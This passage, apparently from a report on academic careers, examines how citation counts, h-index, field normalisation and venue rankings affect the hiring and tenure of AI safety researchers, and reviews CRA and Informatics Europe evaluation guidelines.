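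Honest researchers' numbers can also differ considerably between databases. Koltun and Hafner found about twice as many papers and citations in Google Scholar as in Scopus, which did not index arXiv. Ibrahim and colleagues compared suspicious authors with ordinary ones, and for the ordinary ones, Scopus showed on average 43% fewer citations than Google Scholar in their peak year. If Scopus omitted the example researcher's workshop papers and 43% of the citations to each of the other papers, the h-index would be 5 instead of 7. Google Scholar is noisier, but Scopus may miss much of the discussion in a field that relies on preprints.

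### Growing fields and different subfields

A given h-index also means different things in different fields. Hirsch found that new members of the US National Academy of Sciences had an average h-index of 57 in the biological sciences and 44 in physics and astronomy. He attributed such differences partly to how many references a typical paper has and how many papers each person writes. Similar differences exist within computer science, as the dispute over ICORE's treatment of theorem proving illustrated.

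A field's growth also raises its citation counts. By the tracker's count, the three main machine learning conferences accepted about 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. If every 2025 paper cited ten of the 2024 papers, the average 2024 paper would receive about 13.8 citations, compared with 10 if the conferences had not grown.

Old benchmarks therefore become too easy to meet. In data Vucetic and colleagues collected in 2016, a t10 of 123 put a professor above 60% of senior computer science faculty. By the autumn of 2021, when Temple collected its newer data, the threshold was 154, or 25% higher. These figures cover all of computer science, and the increase in AI may well have been larger. This growth would help a safety researcher in a fast-growing part of machine learning when compared with a colleague in formal methods, but would give no special advantage over other machine learning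 researchers.

### Field-normalised counts

A field-normalised citation count tries to correct for these differences by dividing a paper's citations by the average for similar papers. In OpenAlex's *Citations*, a help page from an open database of research papers, the formula is

citations received / citations expected

OpenAlex scores a paper by dividing the citations it receives in its year of publication and the next three years by the average over the same period for papers of the same year, type and subfield. It treats journal articles and conference papers separately. A score of 2 means that the paper has twice the average number of citations.

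For a safety paper, the result can depend heavily on the choice of subfield. Take paper 4, the SaTML paper with 22 citations, and assume that all of them fall within the four years. The expected numbers in this table are invented:

| Subfield | Expected citations | Score for paper 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 20 | 1.1 |
| Security | 10 | 2.2 |
| Ethics | 5 | 4.4 |

A paper on preventing a model from leaking personal data, for example, could reasonably be classified under either machine learning or ethics. The same citation count might be barely above average for machine learning but outstanding for ethics. OpenAlex assigns each paper to one subfield based on its text, so a differently worded abstract might be enough to change the paper's score.

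Elsevier, which owns Scopus, classifies a paper by its journal's categories, and a paper can have more than one. Elsevier combines the expected numbers for those categories using a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. In its *Field Weighted Citation Impact Calculation example*, a paper with 108 citations belongs to two fields with expected numbers of 26.50 and 13.35. The combined figure is 17.76, so the paper scores 6.08. It would have scored 4.1 in the first field alone and 8.1 in the second. If paper 4 belonged to both machine learning and ethics, its expected number would be 8 and its score 2.75.

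Normalising by subfield cannot correct for differences within the subfield. A paper on agent foundations might be compared with papers on language models, because both count as machine learning. A few very highly cited papers can also raise the average so much that most papers score below 1. OpenAlex's four-year limit excludes later citations, which disadvantages work that other researchers are slow to take up.

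### How committees use the numbers

The best direct evidence is a survey that Ibrahim and colleagues conducted in May 2023. They emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten leading universities, including Stanford, MIT and Oxford, and asked how they evaluated candidates for jobs and promotion. Most respondents said they considered citation counts, and more than 60% of those who did got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Respondents in computer science, mathematics and engineering were more likely to rely on Google Scholar than those in the natural sciences, but no more likely to consider citations.

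Only 574 people replied, fewer than 2% of those contacted, and they came from every discipline. People with strong views about citations may have been more likely to respond. The questions were also about individual habits, so the results can't show how often someone loses out on a job because of low citation numbers. Still, the survey is strong evidence that citation counts play some part at leading universities, and it fits with written criteria such as Michigan State's, which mention citation rates.

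In 2016, Lance Fortnow, then chair of Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science, told Communications of the ACM that publishing in major conferences made a difference but was "only a small part of how we judge candidates". He looked mainly for people whose ideas led their field, which he judged from the work itself and the recommendation letters.

Semantic Scholar calculates an h-index for authors but advises against using it to compare or assess researchers, because citation rates vary between fields and the index ignores differences in career stage. *The h-index* (2021), a review of research on the index, found that most assessments of it seemed to be negative. It also argued that displaying the number on sites such as Google Scholar makes using it seem normal. A reviewer who opens a candidate's profile to find a paper will see the h-index even if the department doesn't ask for it.

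## Whether safety researchers are cited less

Safety researchers don't seem to have low citation counts on average. Under a broad definition of safety, researchers cite safety articles more than other AI articles. The evidence is weaker for particular kinds of safety research. Low counts could hurt safety researchers even in departments with no rule about citations, but there is almost no evidence on what happens to their academic careers.

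### Safety articles and AI articles in general

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. This includes robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and unwanted bias. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO used these labels to develop a classifier for all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO treats the results as estimates, partly because the classifier makes mistakes.

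ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, which averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Its update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, which averaged 28 citations, while the average for AI articles in general was again 16. The lead may have shrunk because the number of safety articles jumped in 2023, and those articles had little time to collect citations.

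The current edition covers 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. It gives average citations by country and organisation, both for safety articles and for all AI articles:

| Country | Safety | All AI | Safety, without top-cited articles | All AI, without top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
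| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Nine countries are in ETO's top ten for both safety and AI articles, and safety articles are cited more on average in all nine. The difference ranges from 11% in the United Kingdom to 94% in Japan. Comparing articles within a country matters because American authors, whose articles tend to be highly cited, wrote 21% of safety articles but 14% of AI articles. The larger American share alone would raise the worldwide average for safety.

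The last two columns leave out the most-cited articles to test whether a few famous papers explain the lead. ETO separately lists the most-cited 10% of each year's articles, so they can be subtracted from the totals. Safety is still ahead in all six countries. The comparison is most even for China, where the subtraction removes about 13% of the articles in each group. The remaining articles average 14.2 citations for safety and 8.5 for AI.

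The weakness of these figures is that they compare safety research with AI research in general, which includes a great deal of applied work. ETO estimates that about a tenth of AI research concerns medicine. One of the ten companies with the most AI articles is the State Grid Corporation of China, whose articles average 10.4 citations. A hiring committee in machine learning would instead compare a safety researcher with people who publish at NeurIPS.

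Articles from the same organisation allow a somewhat closer comparison, and the results are more mixed. Safety articles average more citations than AI articles at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (50.9 against 35.1) and slightly more at Tsinghua University (56.5 against 52.4). Among the nine companies in both top tens, safety articles average more citations at four and fewer at five, including Meta (70.5 against 112.2). Safety research may therefore have no general citation advantage over the other work of strong machine learning groups, but these figures don't show a general disadvantage either.

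### Averages and individual researchers

A researcher can work in a highly cited field and still have few citations. The papers in the example dossier have a mean of 59.3 citations, above ETO's American average for safety, but a median of 18.5, and seven of the ten are below the American average. The researcher's record would look successful to a committee that used the mean, but much more ordinary to one that discounted paper 8 because it appeared at a workshop.

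Whole universities show the same pattern. Carnegie Mellon has the most safety articles in ETO's data, with 646 articles averaging 90.3 citations each. The 126 top-cited articles received about 79% of those citations, and the other 520 average about 24. A new assistant professor there whose safety papers have 24 citations each is therefore doing about as well as most colleagues, though far below the university's average.

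Citations are also concentrated in AI research generally, however. The top-cited articles receive about 68% of the citations to American safety articles and 74% of the citations to American AI articles. This concentration can explain why many safety researchers have modest counts in a highly cited field, but not why they would have lower counts than other machine learning researchers.

An average can also mislead when it mixes different kinds of research. Suppose 90 empirical safety papers average 50 citations and ten conceptual papers average eight. The average for all 100 is 45.8, which looks high but is almost no help in judging the conceptual researchers' prospects.

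ETO's data can't show whether conceptual safety work is cited less, because its definition leaves out much of that work. It excludes research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics requires. Public policy research is less likely to count, and so are papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research. A paper setting out a new way to think about deceptive AI systems could easily be left out. The premise that researchers cite safety papers less is wrong for the broad field ETO measures, but it is untested for some of the work whose authors might have the most reason to complain.

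### Companies and universities

Papers from company laboratories could also raise the average citation count for safety research without helping anyone at a university. The best evidence on the gap between companies and universities is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from OpenAlex, with additions from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

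Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "privacy" and "robustness" to find papers on safety and reliability. They then used a language model to discard about two-thirds of the matches and sort the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. They divided each paper's citations among institutions according to where its authors worked, so OpenAI received half the citations of a paper if two of its four authors worked there.

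Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more safety citations than any of the six universities. Their lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while the universities did relatively better in ethics and bias. The companies' lead in number of papers was much smaller, and only Google DeepMind was ahead of every university.

The true gap is probably even larger, because the data seem to omit about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. By comparison, all of OpenAI's generative AI research in the data had 17,709 citations. Safety is also hard to separate from the rest of machine learning. The missing paper, for example, describes a way to make models follow people's intentions that many developers now use to build products.

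But companies were cited more than universities across generative AI as a whole, averaging 78 citations per paper compared with 22. When Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic, company papers had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for university papers. A university researcher who moved from safety to another part of generative AI would still be competing with better-cited companies.

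The comparison may also favor the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which research to publish, while the university figures include papers from anyone at the university who wrote about language models. Companies also build many of the models that other researchers study, which gives those researchers a reason to cite company papers regardless of the quality of the safety research.

Company papers probably don't account for much of safety's higher average in ETO's figures. The same six American companies are in the top ten for both safety and AI articles, and removing their articles lowers both American averages by similar proportions, from 48.1 to about 41 for safety and from 33.9 to about 29 for AI. The calculation is approximate because it subtracts a paper twice if two of the companies worked on it, and because some of the subtracted papers came from offices abroad. It also leaves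 in articles by OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish too few to be on the list.

The gap matters to a candidate only if someone compares them with company researchers. A committee choosing between two new doctoral graduates has little reason to compare either with researchers at Anthropic. But an external letter writer asked to name the leaders in alignment might well make that comparison, and an assistant professor with 300 citations would then look minor beside people with larger teams and far more computing power.

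### How quickly the citations come

An assistant professor usually has about six years before a tenure decision, so how quickly papers collect citations can matter as much as the eventual total. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this speed for 413 papers on the safety of language models, released between November 2022 and November 2024. The papers cover jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Thirty-one of the papers introduce benchmarks, or standard tests.

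Excluding self-citations, the benchmark papers gained an average of 0.095 citations a day (about 35 a year) and the others 0.114 (about 42 a year). The rates for prompt injection were lower, at about 27 a year for benchmark papers and 17 for the rest. Most of the papers in the example dossier gained citations more slowly than any of these rates. But the sample comes from lists of notable safety papers that volunteers maintain on GitHub, so it leaves out many papers that attracted little attention. It also has no comparison group from outside safety.

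The study is another case where averages mislead. Benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the others 47.8. But when Chu and colleagues compared the papers by rank, they found no significant difference, though benchmark papers tended to rank slightly higher. A few very highly cited papers had raised the average for the larger, non-benchmark group.

They also tested which features of the 31 benchmark papers correlated with faster citation. The h-index of the best-known author had the strongest correlation, at 0.71 (rank correlation) with citations per day. As with famous departments, the reason could be better work or more attention. Either way, a doctoral student with a famous adviser will probably have higher citation counts than an equally good student without one.

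The link with venue was weaker. Chu and colleagues divided the papers into those at CSRankings conferences, those at other conferences, and those that appeared only at workshops or as preprints. The differences in citation speed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072), but a sample of 31 papers is too small to rule out an effect of venue. The weaker link is consistent with the example of paper 8, since a benchmark can spread quickly if other researchers find it useful, whether or not a leading conference has accepted it.

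Researchers in some safety topics also cite unusually recent work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) examines the references in papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and are a common tool in alignment. In reward-model papers published in 2025, the average cited work was 3.6 years old, compared with 5.0 years in papers on evaluation metrics, an older line of research on measuring the quality of generated text. About 62% of references in the reward-model papers were to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in the metrics papers.

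Quick citation in a fast-moving topic helps someone who has just published and is looking for a first job. It helps less at tenure, because the papers from the start of the appointment may already seem out of date. A researcher in such a topic has to keep publishing to maintain a high citation velocity, while someone in a slower field can rely longer on one good result.

### Citations between safety, ethics and machine learning

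A paper can gain many more citations if researchers outside its own specialty use it. Interpretability, the largest safety subfield at the main machine learning conferences, seems to have achieved this in language processing. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers around those published at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences, from 2018 to 2023. Papers on interpretability and analysis were central to the network and well cited outside their own subfield. A survey of 138 people and a close reading of 556 papers also showed that other researchers built on this work. Some of it has little to do with preventing harm, but it shows that researchers can study a model's inner workings and still reach readers outside their subfield.

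Toner and Acharya's 2022 CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, examined robustness, interpretability and reward learning using a map that groups related papers by their citations. No comparable recent study seems to measure how often safety, ethics and mainstream machine learning researchers cite one another.

The closest recent evidence is about co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences, including FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They grouped authors by the words in their papers' titles and abstracts, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a group. 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics.

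Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because they considered it clearer evidence of engagement. People often cite researchers they would never write with, so the result can't show that the two communities ignore each other's papers. But it suggests that safety researchers have few contacts in ethics who might cite their papers or write an independent letter.

Citation rates also differ between subfields of ethics. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examines 692 papers on bias in AI and finds that papers on general fairness methods had significantly more citations than those on language models, recommender systems or graph-based methods. Eight of the 15 most cited papers were about general fairness and only three were about language models. Older papers may have had more time to collect citations, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that work on language models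 always has the highest counts.

### Safety as a fashionable topic

Some researchers would argue the opposite, that safety has become a fashionable topic on which it is easy to get cited. The evidence for this is fairly good. Chu and colleagues counted more than 250,000 papers on language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 50,000 of them about safety. ETO found fewer safety papers than that in all of AI from 2018 to 2023, a gap that also shows how much such counts depend on the definition of safety. Researchers have to compare each new jailbreak attack with earlier ones, so even a mediocre early paper can be cited by hundreds of later ones.

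AI topics seem to have a similar advantage over the rest of science. An essay in Science Editor examined 44,640 publications from 2023 and 2024 with words such as "AI" or "ChatGPT" in their titles, and reports that they have an advantage on field-adjusted citation measures. These measures compare them with other research in the same fields, so the result doesn't show that safety has an advantage over other AI topics, but it does make the general point more plausible.

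If this view is right, a committee should discount some safety researchers' citations instead of worrying that they are too low. A benchmark paper with 100 citations from a crowded year may have influenced fewer people than a theorem with 30. The argument is strongest for crowded topics such as jailbreaks, reward models and interpretability.

The fashion for safety research is much weaker in topics such as agent foundations, and it could even hurt researchers there. A reviewer who has heard that safety papers are highly cited may expect the same of theirs. If the safety papers a reviewer knows usually have 40 citations, a conceptual paper with 15 looks like a failure, even if 15 is good for that kind of work. These researchers might be better off if the committee thought their field was obscure.

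### What is known about careers

Written criteria and the survey of faculty at ten leading universities give some support to the premise that committees rely on venue counts and citation numbers. But no published study seems to compare the hiring or tenure of academic safety researchers with that of similar colleagues. There are no good figures on how many safety researchers apply for faculty jobs, get interviews, or are denied tenure.

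First-hand accounts don't fill the gap. Those from Marius Hobbhahn and from the researchers who spoke to David Krueger explain why people outside universities avoid conferences, but not what happened when someone with a record of workshop papers applied for a job. Accounts by successful professors would be a biased sample, since people who failed to get a job are less likely to be asked about it.

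Publication data can show that safety research has a place at leading universities. ETO counts 452 safety articles from MIT, 445 from Stanford and 412 from Berkeley. These counts don't show whether the universities hire people for their safety research, because many of the authors may be professors who turned to safety after getting tenure or students who will go to companies.

Luo's study of 57 people who gave job talks at a top-30 department is closer to the kind of evidence needed. Someone could label each candidate's papers by topic and compare the safety researchers with the rest. But if safety researchers made up 10% of the sample, there would be only about six of them, and all of them would have already passed the initial screening.

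Strauss and colleagues note that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. This makes their careers harder to interpret, because a CV doesn't show whether a safety researcher who left a university failed to get tenure, expected to fail, or received a better offer.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow people for about ten years after they finish doctorates or postdocs in machine learning. It would classify their research before they applied for jobs, because people may change topics to suit the job they get. It would also separate conceptual from empirical safety research, because a combined result could hide a disadvantage for one.

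A study would need to compare each safety researcher with people from similar universities who graduated in the same year, had equally prominent advisers and worked in the same broad area, such as machine learning or security. Some of these people should work on other fast-growing topics. Otherwise, a difference in citations could come from working on a fashionable topic rather than from working on safety.

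The study should first compare outcomes without controlling for publications or citations, which gives the total difference. If safety researchers get fewer jobs because they have fewer papers at listed conferences, comparing them only with people who have equally few would hide the disadvantage. The study should then add venue counts and citations as controls. If most of the difference vanishes, these measures are a likely explanation. If it remains, committees may dislike the topic itself or receive weaker letters for safety researchers.

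A difference in publications could also reflect a difference in quality, so experts should rate a few papers from each person without knowing where they appeared. If safety researchers whose papers are rated equally good still get fewer interviews, the case for an unfair disadvantage is much stronger.

People who leave for industry need particular care. In this invented example, both groups have the same success rate when they apply:

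| | Safety researchers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| People finishing | 100 | 100 |
| Apply for faculty jobs | 40 | 80 |
| Get a faculty job | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate among everyone | 10% | 20% |
| Success rate among applicants | 25% | 25% |

A study that counted only who became a professor would find safety researchers half as successful. A study of applicants alone would find no difference, but it could miss people who wanted a faculty job and didn't apply because they expected to be rejected. If ten safety researchers had stayed out for that reason, the success rate among those who wanted a job would be 10 out of 50, or 20%. The study therefore has to survey people about their preferences before they apply, and record applications, interviews, offers and the jobs they accept.

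Likewise, when comparing tenure rates, someone who joins a company in the fifth year should count as neither a denial nor a success. The researchers could ask for the person's mid-term review result, then calculate the tenure rate twice, once assuming that everyone who left would have received tenure and once assuming that nobody would. If safety researchers do worse under both assumptions, departures can't explain the result.

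Finding enough applicants is a practical obstacle. A study would need about 250 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 25% to 15%. Roytburg and Miller's data contain 1,233 authors with at least two papers, all of them on safety, but many of these authors presumably work for companies or never apply for faculty jobs. Researchers would probably have to combine several years of applicants from many universities.

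Two smaller studies would be much quicker. One could use the public labels in the AI Safety Research Tracker to compare the median citations of safety papers with those of other papers from the same conference and year, leaving out company papers. This would be a much fairer test of the premise about citations than a comparison with all AI research.

The other is an experiment with real reviewers. Half would receive the example dossier as it stands, and half would receive a copy that differs only in listing paper 8 at ICML instead of a workshop. If the second group invited the candidate to interview more often, the difference could only come from the venue's name.

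## Guidelines of the Computing Research Association and Informatics Europe

Professional bodies in computer science have long advised committees to judge candidates by the content of their work. The main guidelines come from the Computing Research Association (CRA) in North America and from Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research institutes. Universities don't have to follow this advice. If a committee did, the example researcher could ask its members to read paper 8, and the word "workshop" on the CV would matter much less.

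### Conference papers and artifacts

Patterson, Snyder and Ullman wrote the Computing Research Association's 1999 memo for university committees that expected journal articles and sometimes required a minimum number of them. The National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994) had already warned that the "paper counters" on such committees were likely to hold conference papers against a candidate.

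Besides defending conferences, the three authors argued that committees should give credit for artifacts, such as software, chips and robots. They cited Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, who had said that anyone can make something new in a field where people build what they study, so researchers have to show that what they made is better. The authors wanted letter writers to know a candidate's artifacts as well as the papers, because other researchers learn more by running a program than by reading measurements of it.

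They also pointed out that some papers in prestigious venues matter little and some excellent papers appear in lesser ones. They were just as cautious about popularity, because a program can have many users without containing a new idea, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran it. They thought a contribution's depth of influence on other researchers' work matters more than the number of researchers it reaches. A committee that took this view would want to know how other researchers had used paper 8, in addition to its citation count of 310.

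### Citation counts and the wrong databases

Ten years later, citation databases had made it easy to evaluate people by numbers, and Informatics Europe set up a working group under Bertrand Meyer of ETH Zurich. Meyer and colleagues published their first conclusions in *Research Evaluation For Computer Science* (Communications of the ACM, 2009). They considered the 1999 memo insufficient because it predated the widespread use of these databases.

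They mainly criticized the ISI Web of Science, which covered journals much better than conferences. It contained only 38% of the works that computer science publications cited, compared with more than 80% in physics and chemistry. It left out the leading software engineering conference but included one of its workshops, where authors typically tried out ideas that were not yet ready for the main conference. It listed minor papers by Turing Award winner Niklaus Wirth but not his 1970 report on the programming language Pascal.

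Meyer and colleagues made ten recommendations. They wrote that selective conferences and books are important in computer science and that journals do not necessarily carry more prestige. They rejected paper counts as a measure of research value because they measure only productivity. They accepted citation counts as one sign of impact, provided that people interpret them and also use peer review. Interpretation is needed because the paper that introduced NP-completeness, a central idea in the theory of computation, has far fewer citations than a later tutorial, and many authors cite a well-known paper on a communication protocol only to show that their software can find the mistake in it.

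They also described the g-index, which gives more credit than the h-index for a few very influential papers. It is the largest n such that an author's top n papers have at least n² citations in total. The example researcher's ten papers have 593 citations, far more than the 100 needed for a g-index of 10, so only the number of papers limits it. If imaginary papers with no citations were added, the g-index would be 24, because 24² is 576 and 25² is 625. Without paper 8, this figure would fall to 16, but the h-index would not change.

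Meyer and colleagues proposed combining several kinds of evidence rather than replacing numbers with peer review alone. They conceded that peer review can be biased and does not scale up, and that the most competent reviewers are often the busiest.

### Judging a few papers

Computer scientists also worried that their own colleagues rewarded quantity. David Parnas complained in *Stop the Numbers Game* (Communications of the ACM, 2007) that department heads, deans, funders and promotion committees were encouraging younger researchers to do shallow work. The CRA addressed this problem in a second memo, which its board adopted in February 2015. The committee behind it had interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industry units and discussed its draft recommendations with department chairs and deans.

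Friedman and Schneider (2015), in *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, recommended specific numbers:

- **Hiring:** Committees should judge candidates by the contributions in their best one or two publications. Candidates should choose papers in which they played a significant role.
- **Tenure and promotion:** Committees should judge candidates by their three to five most important publications, which can include software and other artifacts. External reviewers should comment on the impact, depth and scholarship of these works. Either the candidate or the reviewers can choose them.

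The memo limits the work on which a committee should base its judgement, but members would still receive the full CV, the letters and the research statement, so they could count papers if they wanted to.

Friedman and Schneider reasoned that people who expect to be judged by how many papers they publish have little incentive to improve each one. They also criticised page limits, which lead authors to leave out data and proofs, and thought that venues for short papers discouraged surveys and work that reframes existing research. Some conceptual safety papers fall into these categories. The memo makes no recommendation on venue lists, but it rules out publication counts and measures derived from them as a primary basis for decisions.

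The memo also has advice relevant to workshops. Friedman and Schneider wanted more meetings without published proceedings, where people could present unfinished work, and suggested accepting these presentations as evidence of progress in annual and third-year reviews. Papers 9 and 10 in the example dossier could help the researcher in those reviews. In a tenure decision, they would matter only if they were among the researcher's most important work.

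They foresaw some side effects. Researchers might avoid projects led by others, since a supporting role would rarely produce one of their best papers, and they might take fewer risks. Once expectations had fallen, committees might start raising them again, for example from one paper a year to two. An editorial in Communications of the ACM said that the memo "may be a game changer" because it was difficult to ask junior researchers to change publication habits that helped them get jobs.

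Informatics Europe's next report, *Informatics Research Evaluation* (Esposito, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2018), gave similar advice. It recommended concentrating on "a relatively small number of high quality publications and artifacts" but did not set a number. It also advised committees to consider best-paper and test-of-time awards, and to treat citation figures as orders of magnitude because they are not very accurate even when several sources are combined. By that standard, the difference between paper 8's 310 citations and paper 9's four is informative, but the difference between paper 8's 310 and paper 1's 120 is much less so.

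Esposito and colleagues also ruled out publication counts, weighted or not, as indicators of research value. The CSRankings adjusted count is a weighted publication count, so a committee that followed this advice would ignore the example researcher's 0.575 points. But Esposito and colleagues also described CORE as an established reference for ranking conferences, so a committee could cite the same report to justify looking up conference grades.

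Dino Mandrioli of the Politecnico di Milano objected to the emphasis on conferences. He argued that journals should remain the best medium for evaluating research, though not the only one, and that conferences should go back to circulating and discussing ideas. He thought that page limits encourage small advances over long-term work, and that reviewers rarely check the technical details in appendices. A committee that looked only at journal papers would count just the example researcher's TMLR paper, which has seven citations.

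### Revisions since 2024

Both bodies have recently updated their advice. In their 2025 statement for the CRA, Amato and colleagues list datasets, benchmarks, open-source software and "early dissemination" among the high-impact ways of sharing research. If paper 8 introduced a widely used benchmark, the researcher could cite this statement to argue that the benchmark deserves credit in its own right. Amato and colleagues also ask departments to describe a subfield's standards openly in tenure files. Unlike the 2015 memo, the statement does not suggest how many papers to consider.

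Informatics Europe circulated a draft of the second revision of its research evaluation report in October 2024 and completed it in March 2025, according to its *Research Evaluation* page. The announcement, *Revised Report on Informatics Research Evaluation*, says that ten national associations endorsed the report. The ACM does not seem to have issued a comparable statement since 2024.

The draft, Informatics Europe's *Informatics Research Evaluation, Revised Report* (2024), keeps the advice to concentrate on a few works and adds trained machine learning models to the outputs that can matter as much as publications. It recommends that authors state who did what, using a standard list of 14 roles such as software, supervision and formal analysis. This could help with the example researcher's eight-author ICML paper, because the author list doesn't show whether the researcher designed the study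 or ran one experiment, and the order of names often means little in computer science.

The draft also warns evaluators of interdisciplinary research that "top venue" lists designed for computer science can overlook good venues in other fields. This warning would fit the FAccT paper if it combined computing with law. However, the draft recommends ICORE and CSRankings for ranking conferences, and neither lists FAccT.

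### Which papers the candidate would submit

Under the 2015 memo, the example researcher could apply for a job with papers 8 and 1. These two have 430 of the researcher's 593 citations, and the NeurIPS paper would reassure readers who still care about venues. For tenure, the researcher could add the ICLR paper and one from SaTML, and nobody would need to count the remaining papers.

Paper 8 would be a good choice only if the researcher had played a major part in it. A strict committee might object that a non-archival paper is not a publication. The memo does not define "publication", so the department would have to decide. The objection would be weaker if the paper came with a benchmark or software that the committee could consider as an artifact.

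The outcome would then depend on what readers and letter writers said about the work. Suppose paper 8 introduced a test of whether a language model conceals information. One letter writer notes that the paper has 310 citations although it appeared only at a workshop. Another explains what earlier tests had missed, reports that 60 of the citing papers used the new test, and names two groups that redesigned their experiments because of it. The second letter follows the 1999 memo because it connects the researcher's idea to a benefit and shows the size of that benefit.

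A close reading could also count against the candidate. The letter writer might find that most of the citing papers mention paper 8 only in passing, or that later work exposed a serious flaw in the test. A less cited SaTML paper that had held up well might then help the candidate more.

### Whether committees have time to read

Reading applicants' papers takes a lot of time when many people apply. If the University of Michigan's committee had read two papers from each of its 591 applicants in 2023–24, it would have read 1,182 papers. At an hour per paper, twenty readers would have needed about 59 hours each. At fifteen minutes per paper, they would have needed about 15 hours each, but fifteen minutes may not be enough to find a mistake or recognise an important idea outside one's specialty.

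A committee could read papers only after a first cut. If it used letters and research statements to choose 100 applicants, it would have 200 papers to read, or ten hours for each of twenty readers. But Friedman and Schneider meant their advice for choosing whom to interview, where it is hardest to follow. In a tenure case the department has one candidate and several years' notice, so reading three to five papers is practical.

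Finding the expertise to evaluate papers is harder than finding the time to read them. A department hiring its first safety researcher may have nobody who can tell whether a paper on scheming is original. Reviewers from machine learning or security can still check the experiments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and letter writers can explain what was new. Venue lists also depend on expertise, because they rely on the judgement of conference reviewers, who may also come from other fields.

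A language model could read every application, and Informatics Europe expected evaluators to start using such models if they had not already. When Informatics Europe tried ChatGPT in 2024, it judged departments by citation numbers and vague descriptions of their strengths. Newer models can presumably read papers much more closely, but a model that gave weight to citations or famous conferences would still be using the shortcuts that reading is supposed to replace. The draft would allow evaluators to use AI if they disclosed it, kept detailed logs, checked important data, and left decisions to a panel with as many human experts as before.

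### Bias in letters

People who write letters may favour their friends, their former students or candidates from famous universities. The 1999 memo acknowledged this but still recommended asking collaborators, competitors, industrial colleagues and users, because they know a contribution best. It described their bias as a drawback of collecting first-hand evidence. The committee would have to take the bias into account and perhaps seek further advice.

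This is a reasonable reply if the committee knows how each writer is connected to the candidate. A co-author can explain who had the idea for paper 8, and a competitor can judge its quality. The committee should give more weight to specific claims it can check, such as which groups adopted a test, than to general praise. None of the CRA or Informatics Europe documents estimates how much bias remains after these precautions.

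Replacing letters with citation counts would not remove the advantage of prestige, since well-known authors may also attract citations more easily. Letters at least contain reasons that others can question.

Some scholars outside computing would rely less on letters. *Evolving Standards and Practices in Tenure and Promotion Reviews* describes the 2006 recommendations of a task force on fields where monographs are the dominant publication. The task force wanted departments to evaluate dossiers in depth themselves instead of relying mainly on the judgment of publishers or outside referees. This would reduce the influence of a candidate's friends elsewhere, but it requires colleagues who understand the work. A large machine learning department might have several people who could judge paper 8, while a small department might have none.

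### Finding independent writers in a small field

A tenure committee needs letter writers who know the work but have no close connection to the candidate. Suppose 25 senior researchers work on agent foundations, and 15 of them have written papers with the candidate, supervised the candidate or shared a grant, which leaves ten. Most of the ten would have to agree to write letters to meet Oregon State's requirement of six to eight, and about half would have to agree to provide the four or five that Amato and colleagues recommend. If only one of the ten dislikes the candidate's approach, that person is quite likely to be among the writers.

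The department can find more letter writers in neighbouring fields. A specialist in formal methods could check the proofs in a paper on agent foundations, and a security researcher could judge an attack on a language model. They may know less about why the problem matters, so the committee could combine their letters with one or two from colleagues closer to the candidate's field.

The committee can also ask researchers at companies for letters. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman objected to rules that allowed letters only from academics, because some of the best experimental researchers worked in industry. Amato and colleagues say laboratory researchers may be "uniquely qualified" reviewers. This advice suits AI safety especially well, since many of its leading researchers work at companies. The committee would still have to ask about joint projects and funding.

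### Evidence that departments follow the advice

The 1999 memo has the clearest evidence of adoption. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes it to support separate criteria for computer science that recognise conference papers and artifacts. At a dean's request, Florida State University's computer science department prepared background notes for readers of its promotion and tenure files and attached the memo. Swarthmore uses a CRA statement similarly.

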